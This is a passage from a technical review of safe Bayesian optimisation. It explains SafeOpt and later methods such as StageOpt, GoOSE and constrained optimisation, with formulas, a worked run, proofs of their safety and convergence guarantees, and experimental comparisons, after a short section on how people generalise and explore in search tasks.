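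In the model, this came mainly from a larger uncertainty bonus. Patients off medication also generalised less than controls, but average randomness was similar in all three groups. The random assignment is good evidence that medication caused the difference between the two patient groups. The psychological meaning of the bonus is less certain, because when the assumed length-scale is short, almost all unopened tiles are equally uncertain, and a large β amounts to a general preference for new tiles.

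People can also adjust how far they generalise. In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues had 274 people search for truffles on 15-by-15 grids in two forests, one with smooth grids (length-scale 16) and one with rough grids (length-scale 2). Participants generalised further and chose more randomly in the smooth forest, but their uncertainty bonus did not differ reliably between forests.

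The last experiment ended by testing whether people had learned to associate each forest with a way of generalising. Participants saw grids with only two opened cells and predicted the reward of a third. They could not tell from the cells how smooth a grid was, yet their predictions stayed closer to the nearest opened cell when the background was the smooth forest. Participants had evidently brought an expectation about similarity to the task. If people do the same when there is a danger threshold, how large a step feels safe may depend on where they have searched before. However, not everyone adapted, and estimates of generalisation were less consistent between odd and even rounds than estimates of the uncertainty bonus.

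### Avoiding uncertainty without danger

A positive β in these experiments means that people were drawn to uncertain options overall. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports a systematic exception. Each round had four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. The 194 participants had to work out which deck on each table contained more of a given colour. On every trial, they chose between two tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing until a test at the end, so they had no immediate reward to protect, and no card could harm them.

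Participants usually chose the table they knew less about. But in about a fifth of trials, they were very uncertain about both tables, and then they preferred the one they knew better. People who were more drawn to uncertainty in general also avoided it more in these trials, so the tendency was not just a weakness of poor learners. Among people equally drawn to uncertainty, though, those who avoided it more in these trials did worse on the test.

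The researchers suggest that avoiding uncertainty saves mental effort, but their evidence is indirect. They couldn't measure the time saved by avoidance, because choices between two poorly known tables are also harder. Instead they examined a related habit, returning to the table chosen last, and found that people made these choices faster.

People who stick to familiar choices under a danger threshold are not necessarily responding to the danger. They may want to save effort or collect a known reward, and perhaps they are anxious. To isolate the threshold's effect, researchers need to compare how the same people play in rounds with and without it.

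## SafeOpt: searching only among inputs judged safe

The simplest way to make GP-UCB safe is to run it only on inputs already certified as safe. That search can stop too early because it skips mediocre inputs whose results could certify better ones. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues presented in 2015, therefore selects trials that could certify new inputs as well as trials that could find a better output.

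### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite list of inputs D, such as the settings on a grid. It begins each round by updating the Gaussian process with all results so far, which gives an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ for every input. It keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps all the earlier intervals for the same input, so the lower bound l_t(x) never falls and the upper bound u_t(x) never rises. The lower bound for the starting point is initially h, because the searcher already knows that this input is safe.

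The algorithm then computes the certified set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. This is the slope calculation from the nerve stimulator example, except that it uses the lower bound l_t(x) instead of the exact score.

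Within the certified set, SafeOpt looks for maximisers, the inputs that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')\}.$$

An input drops out of M_t when its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other certified input. The algorithm also looks for expanders, the inputs whose results could certify something new:

$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \notin S_t\}.$$

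The formula for expanders is the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. An input is an expander if the highest result that is plausible under the model would be enough to certify another input.

Finally, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain input that is a maximiser, an expander or both:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} w_t(x), \qquad w_t(x) = u_t(x) - l_t(x).$$

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

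```
start with S = the starting point (or several)
interval(x) = [h, ∞) for x in S, and (−∞, ∞) for all other x

repeat:
    update the Gaussian process with all results so far
    for every x in D:
        interval(x) = overlap of interval(x) and μ(x) ± β·σ(x)
        l(x), u(x)  = the two ends of interval(x)

    S = every x' in D with l(x) − L·d(x,x') ≥ h for some x in S
    M = every x in S with u(x) ≥ the highest l in S
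    G = every x in S with u(x) − L·d(x,x') ≥ h for some x' outside S

    if u(x) − l(x) ≤ ε for every x in M and G:
        return the x in S with the highest l(x)

    try the x in M or G with the largest u(x) − l(x)
```

SafeOpt uses the accuracy ε only to decide when to stop, not to choose trials. It returns the certified input with the highest lower bound, so a high prediction is not enough if its interval is wide.

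SafeOpt tries the most uncertain certified input that could be the best or could certify a neighbour. It skips inputs that have no chance of doing either, including uncertain ones well inside the certified set. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) argue that choosing the most uncertain input from the whole certified set would waste trials on learning the entire function. They also note that the most uncertain inputs usually lie at the edge of the certified set, so SafeOpt uses most of its early trials to expand that set.

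### Certifying with a slope limit or with the confidence bound

The original algorithm needs a value for L. If L is too small, the algorithm can certify unsafe inputs, and if it is too large, the search may make no progress. Users can't safely estimate L during the search because, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the trials needed for an estimate would already have to be safe.

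The kernel already contains an assumption about how fast f changes, and the 2015 paper suggests using it. An input can also count as certified when its own lower confidence bound is at least h. Combining the two tests gives the condition

$$\max\{\,l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x'),\; l_t(x')\,\} \ge h.$$

Sui and colleagues add that in practice one can set L to infinity, which removes the slope test and leaves only the confidence bound. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* uses this version with β = 2, so it certifies inputs the same way as the earlier worked example.

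Without L, the algorithm checks whether each certified input x is an expander by computing what the lower bounds at all other inputs would be if trying x gave a noiseless result equal to its upper bound u_t(x). If any input outside the certified set would then have a lower bound of at least h, x is an expander.

This test is slow because it refits the model for every candidate. The quadrotor paper avoids most of this work by checking only the certified inputs that are more uncertain than every maximiser, starting with the most uncertain, and stopping at the first expander. This is enough because the algorithm only tries the most uncertain candidate.

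Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version without L, which uses only confidence bounds, is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ if β is large enough, but they say it is difficult to prove that it explores everything within reach. They also drop the rule that intervals can only shrink, so an unexpectedly low result can remove any input except the starting point from the certified set.

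Fiedler and colleagues prefer to keep L, arguing that an algorithm should use it when it is known. A third option is to derive the limit on change from the norm of f. If the norm is at most B and the prior variance is 1, the outputs of two inputs with correlation ρ differ by at most B√(2 − 2ρ). *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the norm this way and recovers a guarantee of exploration as well as safety, though it needs a valid B. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still uses the confidence-bound test, trying only inputs whose lower bounds are above the threshold, but derives the bounds differently.

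### A worked run

In the earlier example, the prior mean and danger threshold were both 0, the prior variance and length-scale were both 1, and the only result was a noiseless 2 at input 0. Suppose the searcher can choose only inputs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and the algorithm certifies inputs as safe using the confidence bound with β = 2.

| Input | Prediction | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified |
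|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 2.71 | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.21 | −0.38 | 2.80 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | −1.24 | 2.54 | no |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | −1.71 | 2.25 | no |

The highest lower bound in the certified set is 2, at input 0. Input 0.5 is a maximiser because its upper bound of 2.71 exceeds 2. Input 0 is also a maximiser, but its output is already known exactly.

To see whether 0.5 is an expander, the algorithm pretends that a trial there gave 2.71. Adding a noiseless result y at an input z changes the prediction and variance at any other input x as follows:

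$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{c(x,z)}{\sigma^2(z)}\,\big(y - \mu(z)\big), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma^2(x) - \frac{c(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2(z)}.$$

Here c(x, z) is the covariance between the outputs at x and z, given the earlier results. For x = 1.0 and z = 0.5, the covariance was 0.882 before any trial. The result at input 0 accounts for 0.882 × 0.607 = 0.535 of that, leaving 0.347. The variance at 0.5 is 0.221, so the ratio in the first formula is 0.347/0.221 = 1.57.

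The pretended result is 0.94 higher than the prediction at 0.5. The prediction at 1.0 therefore rises by 1.57 × 0.94 = 1.48, from 1.21 to 2.69. The variance there falls from 0.632 by 0.347²/0.221 = 0.545, to 0.087, which is a standard deviation of 0.30. The new lower bound at 1.0 is 2.10, well above the threshold. The same calculation for the other inputs gives these values:

| Input | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Would be certified |
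|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.69 | 0.30 | 2.10 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2.01 | 0.66 | 0.70 | yes |
| 2.0 | 1.14 | 0.89 | −0.64 | no |

Input 0.5 is therefore an expander. Input 0 is not, because its upper bound equals the result already observed there, so pretending to observe that result again changes nothing. SafeOpt tries 0.5 because the interval there is 1.88 wide, while the interval at 0 has no width.

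The real result will usually be lower than 2.71. A result of at least about 1.37 would certify input 1.0, and a result of at least 2.22 would also certify 1.5. Suppose the result is 1.8. Input 1.0 then has a lower bound of 0.68 and an upper bound of 1.86. It joins the certified set but isn't a maximiser, because its upper bound is below the value of 2 at input 0. It is still an expander, because a result of 1.86 there would certify 1.5 and 2.0. SafeOpt therefore tries it next, even though it has almost no chance of being the best input under the model.

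GP-UCB restricted to the certified set would instead choose input 0 again, because the upper bounds at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 are now 2.00, 1.80 and 1.86. A noiseless repeat adds no information, so GP-UCB would keep choosing input 0 forever, even though a better input may lie at 1.5 or beyond, where the upper bounds are all slightly above 2.

The original slope test leads to the same two choices if L = 3. The result of 2 at input 0 certifies every input within 2/3 = 0.67, which includes 0.5. A result of 2.71 at 0.5 would certify inputs within 0.90 of it, so 0.5 is an expander. The actual result of 1.8 certifies inputs within 0.60, which includes 1.0. With L = 2, the first result would already have certified 1.0. With L = 5, it would certify only inputs within 0.40, which is less than one grid step, so the search would stay at its starting point.

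### The reachable optimum

A safe search can't promise to find the best input overall, so Sui and colleagues needed a fairer standard. They asked which inputs a searcher could ever certify from the starting point, knowing L and able to learn f to within an error of ε. In one step, the searcher can extend a set S to

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

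Each newly certified input can certify others in turn. Repeating the step from the starting set S_0 until it adds nothing more gives the reachable set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The reachable optimum is the best input in that set, and its output is

$$f^*_\varepsilon = \max_{x \in \bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x).$$

In the worked run, L = 3 and the true outputs at inputs 0, 0.5 and 1.0 are 2, 1.8 and 1.6. The output could fall by as much as 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 with each grid step. A searcher with exact knowledge of f can move from 1.0 to 1.5, because 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is above 0. With an error of 0.2, the searcher can't make that move, because 1.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.1. The reachable set then ends at 1.0 and the reachable optimum is input 0, even if the true output at 2.0 is 3.

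Under this definition, the starting point's output must also exceed h by some margin, because if it is exactly h, no neighbour ever qualifies. The quadrotor paper says that in its version, a threshold equal to the initial controller's performance would likewise have prevented any expansion.

Sui and colleagues say that no algorithm that learns f only to within ε could certify an input outside the reachable set. This is true if slope is the only evidence, but a kernel can support further conclusions. In the worked run, for example, the pretended result certified 1.5 directly from 0.5, which the slope test with L = 3 would not allow. A version of SafeOpt that uses confidence bounds can therefore sometimes go beyond the reachable set as defined here.

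### What the theorem promises

The 2015 theorem makes five assumptions:

- The list of inputs D is finite.
- The norm of f relative to the kernel is at most a known number B.
- The output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and L is known.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and its size never exceeds a known limit σ_n.
- The starting set contains at least one input, and every input in it is safe.

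The user also has to compute β from B, δ and the information gain γ_t, using the 2015 formula given earlier. Let $\hat x_t$ be the certified input with the highest lower bound after t rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for all } t \ge 1,$$

$$f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

The first line means that every trial is safe, however long the search lasts. According to the second, the answer after t* trials is within ε of the reachable optimum. The number t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

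$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})},$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of inputs that would be reachable with exact knowledge of f. More reachable inputs, a larger β and a larger information gain all raise the bound, and halving ε at least quadruples it.

Since β_t and γ_t both grow with t, the condition can hold only if β_t²γ_t grows more slowly than t. The 2015 paper notes that for a finite list of inputs, γ_t is at most about |D| ln(t|D|), which grows slowly enough. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* does not prove the corresponding growth rate for its own bounds, so its convergence in finite time remains conditional.

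The bound is a worst case and extremely loose. Suppose that seven inputs are reachable, σ_n and ε are both 0.5, β is 4 and γ is 3. The formula then gives about 7,600 trials, and more once the growth of β and γ is included. With the β of 366 that the 2015 formula gave in the earlier example, the figure is about 64 million. No neurologist could use these figures to plan a search. The theorem does establish that the algorithm will not stay stuck forever while something useful is still reachable.

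### Why the theorem holds

The proof requires the true function to lie inside its confidence bounds at every input in every round. The uniform bounds described earlier ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof, which Berkenkamp and colleagues write out in full, is deterministic.

Every input x′ in the certified set is safe as long as the confidence bounds hold. For each such x′, some input x satisfies l_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. The true output f(x) is at least l_t(x), and f(x′) can be at most L d(x, x′) lower than f(x), so f(x′) ≥ h. The proof relies on a single event, that the bounds hold at every trial, so the risk doesn't add up as the search continues.

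For convergence, consider a period in which the certified set stays the same. Upper bounds can only fall and the highest lower bound can only rise, so no new maximisers or expanders appear. SafeOpt always tries the most uncertain of them, which means that all the others have intervals at least as narrow. A trial at a very uncertain input also yields a lot of information, and the total information from t trials is at most γ_t. Wide intervals therefore can't persist. If the period began at round t_0, then in round t the interval at the chosen input satisfies

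$$w_t(x_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{C\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}}.$$

The right-hand side eventually drops below ε as long as β_t²γ_t grows more slowly than t. At that point, every maximiser and expander has an interval no wider than ε.

Suppose some input x′ outside the certified set is reachable in one step from a certified input x, so that f(x) − ε − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander. Its interval is then at most ε wide, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε, which is high enough to certify x′. Therefore, either the certified set grows or it already contains the whole ε-reachable set.

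Each time the certified set grows, it gains at least one input. It can never extend beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, because its lower bounds never exceed the true outputs. There is therefore at most one period for each reachable input, plus a last period in which nothing is added, which gives the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1$ in the trial bound.

The best certified input is always a maximiser, because its upper bound is at least its true output, which is at least as high as any other certified input's lower bound. Once its interval is no wider than ε, its lower bound is within ε of its true output. SafeOpt returns the input with the highest lower bound, so the true output of that input is at most ε below the best certified input's.

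A similar theorem holds for the mixed version, which accepts either the slope test or the confidence bound. The theorem replaces $|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1$ with |D|, the total number of inputs, which makes the trial bound worse. Sui and colleagues still expected this version to do better in some applications, because it expands more aggressively and depends less on the choice of L.

### The 2015 tests

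Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with SAFE-UCB, their name for GP-UCB restricted to the certified set. All three comparisons ran on computers, using random functions or recorded data.

The first test matched the theory's assumptions as closely as possible. The researchers drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid of inputs. For each function they chose 100 random starting points with outputs above the threshold, and SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB searched from each one for 100 trials. The researchers estimated L from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same process. They scored each search by the gap between the reachable optimum and the best output found so far.

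SafeOpt had a smaller average gap than SAFE-UCB. In some runs, SAFE-UCB did not try inputs at the edge of the certified set whose outputs were barely above the threshold, and it got stuck at a local optimum, as in the worked run. GP-UCB was not confined to the reachable set, so it often found outputs above the reachable optimum, but a number of its trials were unsafe. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely tried inputs with outputs below the threshold.

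For film recommendation, the team used the MovieLens-100k dataset, which contains ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 people for 1,682 films. They described each film by 20 numbers derived from the ratings of a training group, so "nearby" films were ones that similar people liked. For each new user, the algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated, and they received that rating as the result. The danger threshold was the mean of all ratings, and each search lasted up to 300 recommendations.

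All three algorithms found top-rated films quickly, because ratings take only five values. They differed in how much they explored before suggesting a film rated below the threshold, which GP-UCB did considerably sooner than the others. For one user, the search began with *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. When the search continued after a violation, GP-UCB recommended practically every reachable film, but the average rating of its recommendations was lower. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB.

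The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. An electrode array stimulated the spinal cord, and the researchers measured the resulting activity in the leg muscles. Each input was four numbers giving the positions of the two electrodes in use. The dataset held 351 stimulations with 126 configurations. As with the films, GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the threshold, whereas both safe algorithms explored a large part of the reachable set and achieved clearly better average responses.

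These results support the basic idea, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The random functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithms assumed, and the team fitted the kernel for the spinal test to the experimental data, which a therapist would not have for a new patient. The paper doesn't report the exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from its descriptions that the experiments used a rule of thumb for β instead of the theorem's formula. SAFE-UCB did almost as well as SafeOpt on the films and the spinal data, so looking for expanders showed a clear advantage only on the random functions.

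### Several safety measurements

The original SafeOpt applies a safety threshold only to the objective function. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who published an extension in a journal in 2021, argue that performance and safety often conflict. For example, a robot's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle. When they tuned a quadrotor for accurate tracking with a threshold on tracking performance alone, the search moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers and ended in a serious crash.

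Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), learns the objective f and q safety functions g_1, …, g_q at the same time. Every trial returns q + 1 measurements, and each function has its own confidence bounds. An input belongs to the certified set only if it passes the test for every safety function:

$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\ \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : l^{\,i}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h_i\}.$$

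The evidence for different safety functions may come from different inputs. A trial at 1.0 mA might show that the patient's heart rate will be safe at 1.25 mA, while a trial at 0.75 mA shows that the discomfort at 1.25 mA will be tolerable. SafeOpt won't try 1.25 mA unless it has both pieces of evidence.

The maximisers depend only on the bounds for f, and the expanders only on the bounds for the safety functions. An input is an expander if an optimistic result there for at least one safety function would make some input outside the certified set pass that function's test. This rule is generous because the outside input may still fail the tests for the other safety functions. The algorithm then tries the maximiser or expander with the widest interval for any of the q + 1 functions.

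Comparing widths this way is a problem in practice when the functions have different units, because an interval of 10 beats per minute would always look wider than an interval of 0.5 on a comfort scale. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or dividing each width by a measure of how much that function varies under the prior.

The theorem carries over almost unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies all the safety constraints, and after enough trials the answer is within ε of the reachable optimum. One δ covers all the functions together, so extra constraints don't multiply the risk. They do affect the trial bound, which now contains the information gain for (q + 1)t measurements instead of t. The team also replaced the 2015 formula for β with a much smaller one, based on a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

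$$\beta_t = B + 4\sigma_n\sqrt{\gamma_{(q+1)(t-1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With B = 2, an information gain of 3, δ = 0.05 and σ_n = 0.5, this gives β = 7.3, compared with 366 from the original formula. Even so, the researchers used β = 2 in their quadrotor trials. They describe a constant β as roughly limiting the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search.

The same framework can handle conditions that the searcher doesn't control, such as a robot's battery level or the speed it has to fly at. The kernel then also describes how similar two conditions are, so results under one condition help certify inputs under another. The algorithm computes the certified set separately for the current condition, and the guarantee requires that this set is never empty. If the algorithm can't certify any input under an unfamiliar condition, it has to stop and ask an expert for a new starting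 point.

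## What the safety rule costs an algorithm, and how later methods reduce the cost

SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the reachable optimum, and doing so may take many trials. To see what an algorithm loses by never trying an unsafe input, suppose there are nine inputs, an objective function f with two peaks, and a separate safety function g with a danger threshold of 0.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
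|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective f | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Safety g | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

An unconstrained search uses only f and ends at input 8, which has the highest output (10) but is unsafe. A constrained search may try unsafe inputs but has to return a safe one, so it ends at input 7, with an output of 8. A safe search that starts at input 1 ends at input 3, with an output of 6. If g can change by at most 3 per step, the safe search can certify inputs 2, 3 and 4 one after another, but g is only 1 at input 4, which is too low to certify anything beyond it.

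Requiring the answer to be safe lowers the best achievable value from 10 to 8, and requiring the search to be safe as well lowers it to 6. If the threshold applied to f itself, the first loss would disappear, but the second could remain.

The result also depends on the starting point. A safe search that starts at input 6 is right next to the best safe input, but the value of 1 there doesn't certify either neighbour as safe. However many trials it ran, the search would stay at input 6 with an output of 5, which is worse than the result of starting at input 1. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) state as a formal result in *GoSafeOpt* that if SafeOpt can't discover the best safe input from its starting set, it can't discover it later either.

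### When caution pays

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, studied these effects on a two-dimensional function with four peaks. At the lower of their two thresholds, 65 per cent of the inputs were unsafe, and a single safe region contained three of the peaks, including the highest. At the higher threshold, 75 per cent were unsafe and each peak had its own safe region. In runs of 100 trials, the researchers compared versions of SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB with two evolutionary algorithms, one of which ignored safety. Evolutionary algorithms create new inputs by combining and slightly altering earlier good ones.

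When the search started near the most isolated peak, no algorithm escaped it, not even the one that ignored safety, so the safety rule was not the only obstacle. The evolutionary algorithms changed inputs by small amounts, which probably kept them close to where they started.

With ten starting points spread over two of the lower peaks, the version of SafeOpt that uses only confidence bounds made no unsafe trials but settled on one of the lower peaks. The corresponding version of SAFE-UCB found the highest peak at the lower threshold, with many unsafe trials, but did not find it at the higher threshold. The original SafeOpt, which uses a slope limit, hardly improved on its starting points. The researchers had set this limit to the function's steepest slope, which occurs at the edges of the range, so the algorithm searched as cautiously everywhere as it needed to at the edges.

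When runs continued after unsafe trials, both evolutionary algorithms found better inputs than SafeOpt at the higher threshold, but they made more unsafe trials. The ranking changed when the researchers ended each run at the first unsafe result, as in a threshold round. The evolutionary algorithm that tried to avoid unsafe inputs then did very badly because its runs ended early, and the confidence-bound versions of SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB did best. Caution can therefore improve the result of a search that ends at the first unsafe trial.

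### Constrained Bayesian optimisation

If unsafe trials are acceptable, an algorithm can weigh the chance of a violation against the possible gain. A common method, which Michael Gelbart and colleagues described in 2014, multiplies the expected improvement of an input by its probability of being safe:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\cdot P\big(g(x)\ge h\big).$$

Expected improvement is the average amount by which an input would beat the best safe output so far, f⁺, counting any shortfall as zero. With z = (μ − f⁺)/σ and φ for the density of the standard normal distribution, it equals

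$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \big(\mu(x)-f^+\big)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z).$$

Suppose one input has an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being safe, and another has an expected improvement of 1.5 and a 50 per cent chance. Their scores are 0.495 and 0.75, so the algorithm picks the second input, which has an even chance of violating the constraint. The weighting steers the search away from inputs that are probably unsafe, but a large enough expected improvement can outweigh any risk.

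This constrained method is often fast. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. In two runs, it found its best controller after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. Their safe algorithm, GoSafe, found a similarly good controller without dropping the pole, but it ran 120 trials before it began to look outside its first safe region. The speed comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the constrained method a length-scale ten times as long to help it explore faster.

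On a simulated robot arm with four settings to tune, Sukhija and colleagues found that the constrained method performed about as well as their safe algorithm. It averaged more than 15 unsafe trials, while the safe algorithm had none.

The constrained method loses its advantage if it must meet the same safety requirement as a safe method. In their 2018 paper, Sui and colleagues aimed for at most a 10 per cent chance of any violation in a whole run, so they divided this risk among the trials. With 100 trials, that leaves 0.1 per cent for each. Under this limit, the constrained method failed to find the best input, while SafeOpt succeeded. One likely reason is that expected improvement assigns no value to certifying new inputs as safe, so the method is unlikely to select a mediocre input at the edge of the safe region.

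### How much slower a safe search has to be

Even when the best input is reachable, a safe search may have to approach it in small steps. Suppose there is no noise, the score changes by at most L per milliampere, and no score along the way is more than m above the threshold. A trial can then certify inputs at most m/L away, so covering a distance D takes at least

$$\frac{D\,L}{m}$$

steps. No algorithm that must be certain of safety can do better using only the slope limit, because the score might fall at the steepest allowed rate just beyond the last trial.

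With L = 4, going from 0.5 to 3.5 mA takes at least four steps if the margin is 3 points and at least twelve if it is 1 point. An unconstrained search could try 3.5 mA immediately. Raising the threshold reduces the margin, so a stricter safety rule increases the number of steps.

Safety can also be stricter in another sense, by allowing a smaller probability δ of any unsafe trial. Sukhija and colleagues point out that a larger δ makes more inputs available in each round, so the search converges faster but makes more unsafe trials. The theorems suggest that the cost of a smaller δ is modest. The 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues uses the multiplier

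$$\beta_t = B + \sigma_n\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Reducing the allowed risk δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises β from 3.87 to 4.34 when B = 2, the information gain is 3 and σ_n = 0.5. The bound on the number of trials grows with β², so making the risk 50 times smaller raises the bound by about a quarter.

Such theorems give a number of trials that is sufficient but may be more than necessary, so they can't prove that a smaller δ must slow the search. The step-counting argument does prove a minimum, but only for noise-free searches that rely on a slope limit.

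The trade-off between safety and efficiency also appears outside Gaussian process methods. Mahajan and Seymour describe exploration rules that favour situations the learner can control. These rules need little computation and are safer, but they are less efficient because the learner gains most of its experience in predictable places.

### Expanding first, then optimising

SafeOpt mixes expanding the certified set with searching for the best input, because each trial goes to whichever maximiser or expander is most uncertain. StageOpt, from the 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues, separates the two. In the first stage, it tries only expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. In the second, it runs an ordinary algorithm such as GP-UCB inside the certified set. The first stage can end after a fixed number of trials, or when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

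Unlike SafeOpt, StageOpt therefore never has to compare the uncertainty of f with that of a safety function, which is a problem when their units differ. It can also save measurements. For example, a therapist could ask a patient only about comfort during the first stage and start measuring the benefit later.

The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, all trials in the first stage are safe, and after enough of them the certified set covers everything reachable with an error of ε. The number of trials this takes has the same form as in SafeOpt's theorem. The second stage then finds an input within ζ of the best output in that set after Y trials, where Y is the smallest whole number that satisfies

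$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\left(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y}+\sigma_n\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\big(\gamma_Y+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}\right)\le \zeta.$$

With δ = 0.05, seven reachable inputs, errors of 0.5 and the other numbers as before, StageOpt's first stage needs at most about 7,100 trials and its second about 5,800, if the information gain stays at 3. SafeOpt's theorem with the same β gives a limit of 7,100 for the whole search. The theorems therefore don't show that StageOpt is faster, and the evidence that it is comes from experiments.

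Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions on a 25 by 25 grid. They used 30 combinations of objective and safety functions, with ten starting points for each and 100 trials per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the certified set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at most. It expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner, although the two performed similarly in a simple case with one safety function. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the objective, which favours StageOpt unless the user rescales the data for SafeOpt.

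StageOpt does not take f into account while it expands the safe region. Even if a patient already has an excellent setting and the remaining uncertified settings are unlikely to beat it, StageOpt will still use trials to find out whether they are safe.

### Expanding only where it could help

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives an example in which StageOpt keeps trying inputs near the edge of the safe region even though the best input is already known to be safe. The paper's own algorithm, GoOSE, expands the set of inputs certified as safe only when an ordinary optimiser selects an input outside it.

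GoOSE keeps two sets. One is the certified set. The other, the optimistic set, also includes inputs that might still turn out to be safe and reachable. Each round then works as follows:

1. An ordinary optimiser, such as GP-UCB, suggests an input from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is certified, GoOSE tries it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful it would be to certify them. For example, it can favour those on a short path to the suggestion.
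4. It finds the highest-ranked input that a good result at some certified input could certify, and tries the most uncertain certified input that could do so.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has either certified the suggestion or ruled it out, and then asks the optimiser for a new one.

Suppose a setting has a score of 9 and no uncertified setting has an upper bound above 8. GP-UCB will not suggest any of the uncertified settings, so GoOSE stops expanding. SafeOpt and StageOpt would continue until they had estimated every expander to within ε.

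GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Its trial bound has the same form as SafeOpt's, but that many trials would cover exploring everything reachable, which GoOSE does only if the optimiser keeps suggesting inputs not yet known to be safe. After at most that many safety trials, the optimiser behaves as if it had been given the safe region at the start, so it keeps any no-regret guarantee it had, but only for inputs in that region. GoOSE can't cross an unsafe valley either.

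In tests on random functions, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt, with a larger advantage in two dimensions than in one. This makes sense because the boundary is longer in two dimensions. A certified interval has two ends, while a certified square of 15 by 15 inputs has 56 inputs along its edge. However, average regret counts every mediocre trial at the boundary, so the methods' final answers might differ less.

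The researchers also measured the benefit on a related problem, using maps of Mars to simulate a rover that must reach a target without climbing slopes that are too steep. To find its first path, GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many samples as an earlier method that explored safely without regard to the target. If GoOSE ranked all uncertified inputs as equally useful, it would expand the set of certified inputs in the same way as the earlier method, so this comparison nearly isolates the benefit of aiming at a goal.

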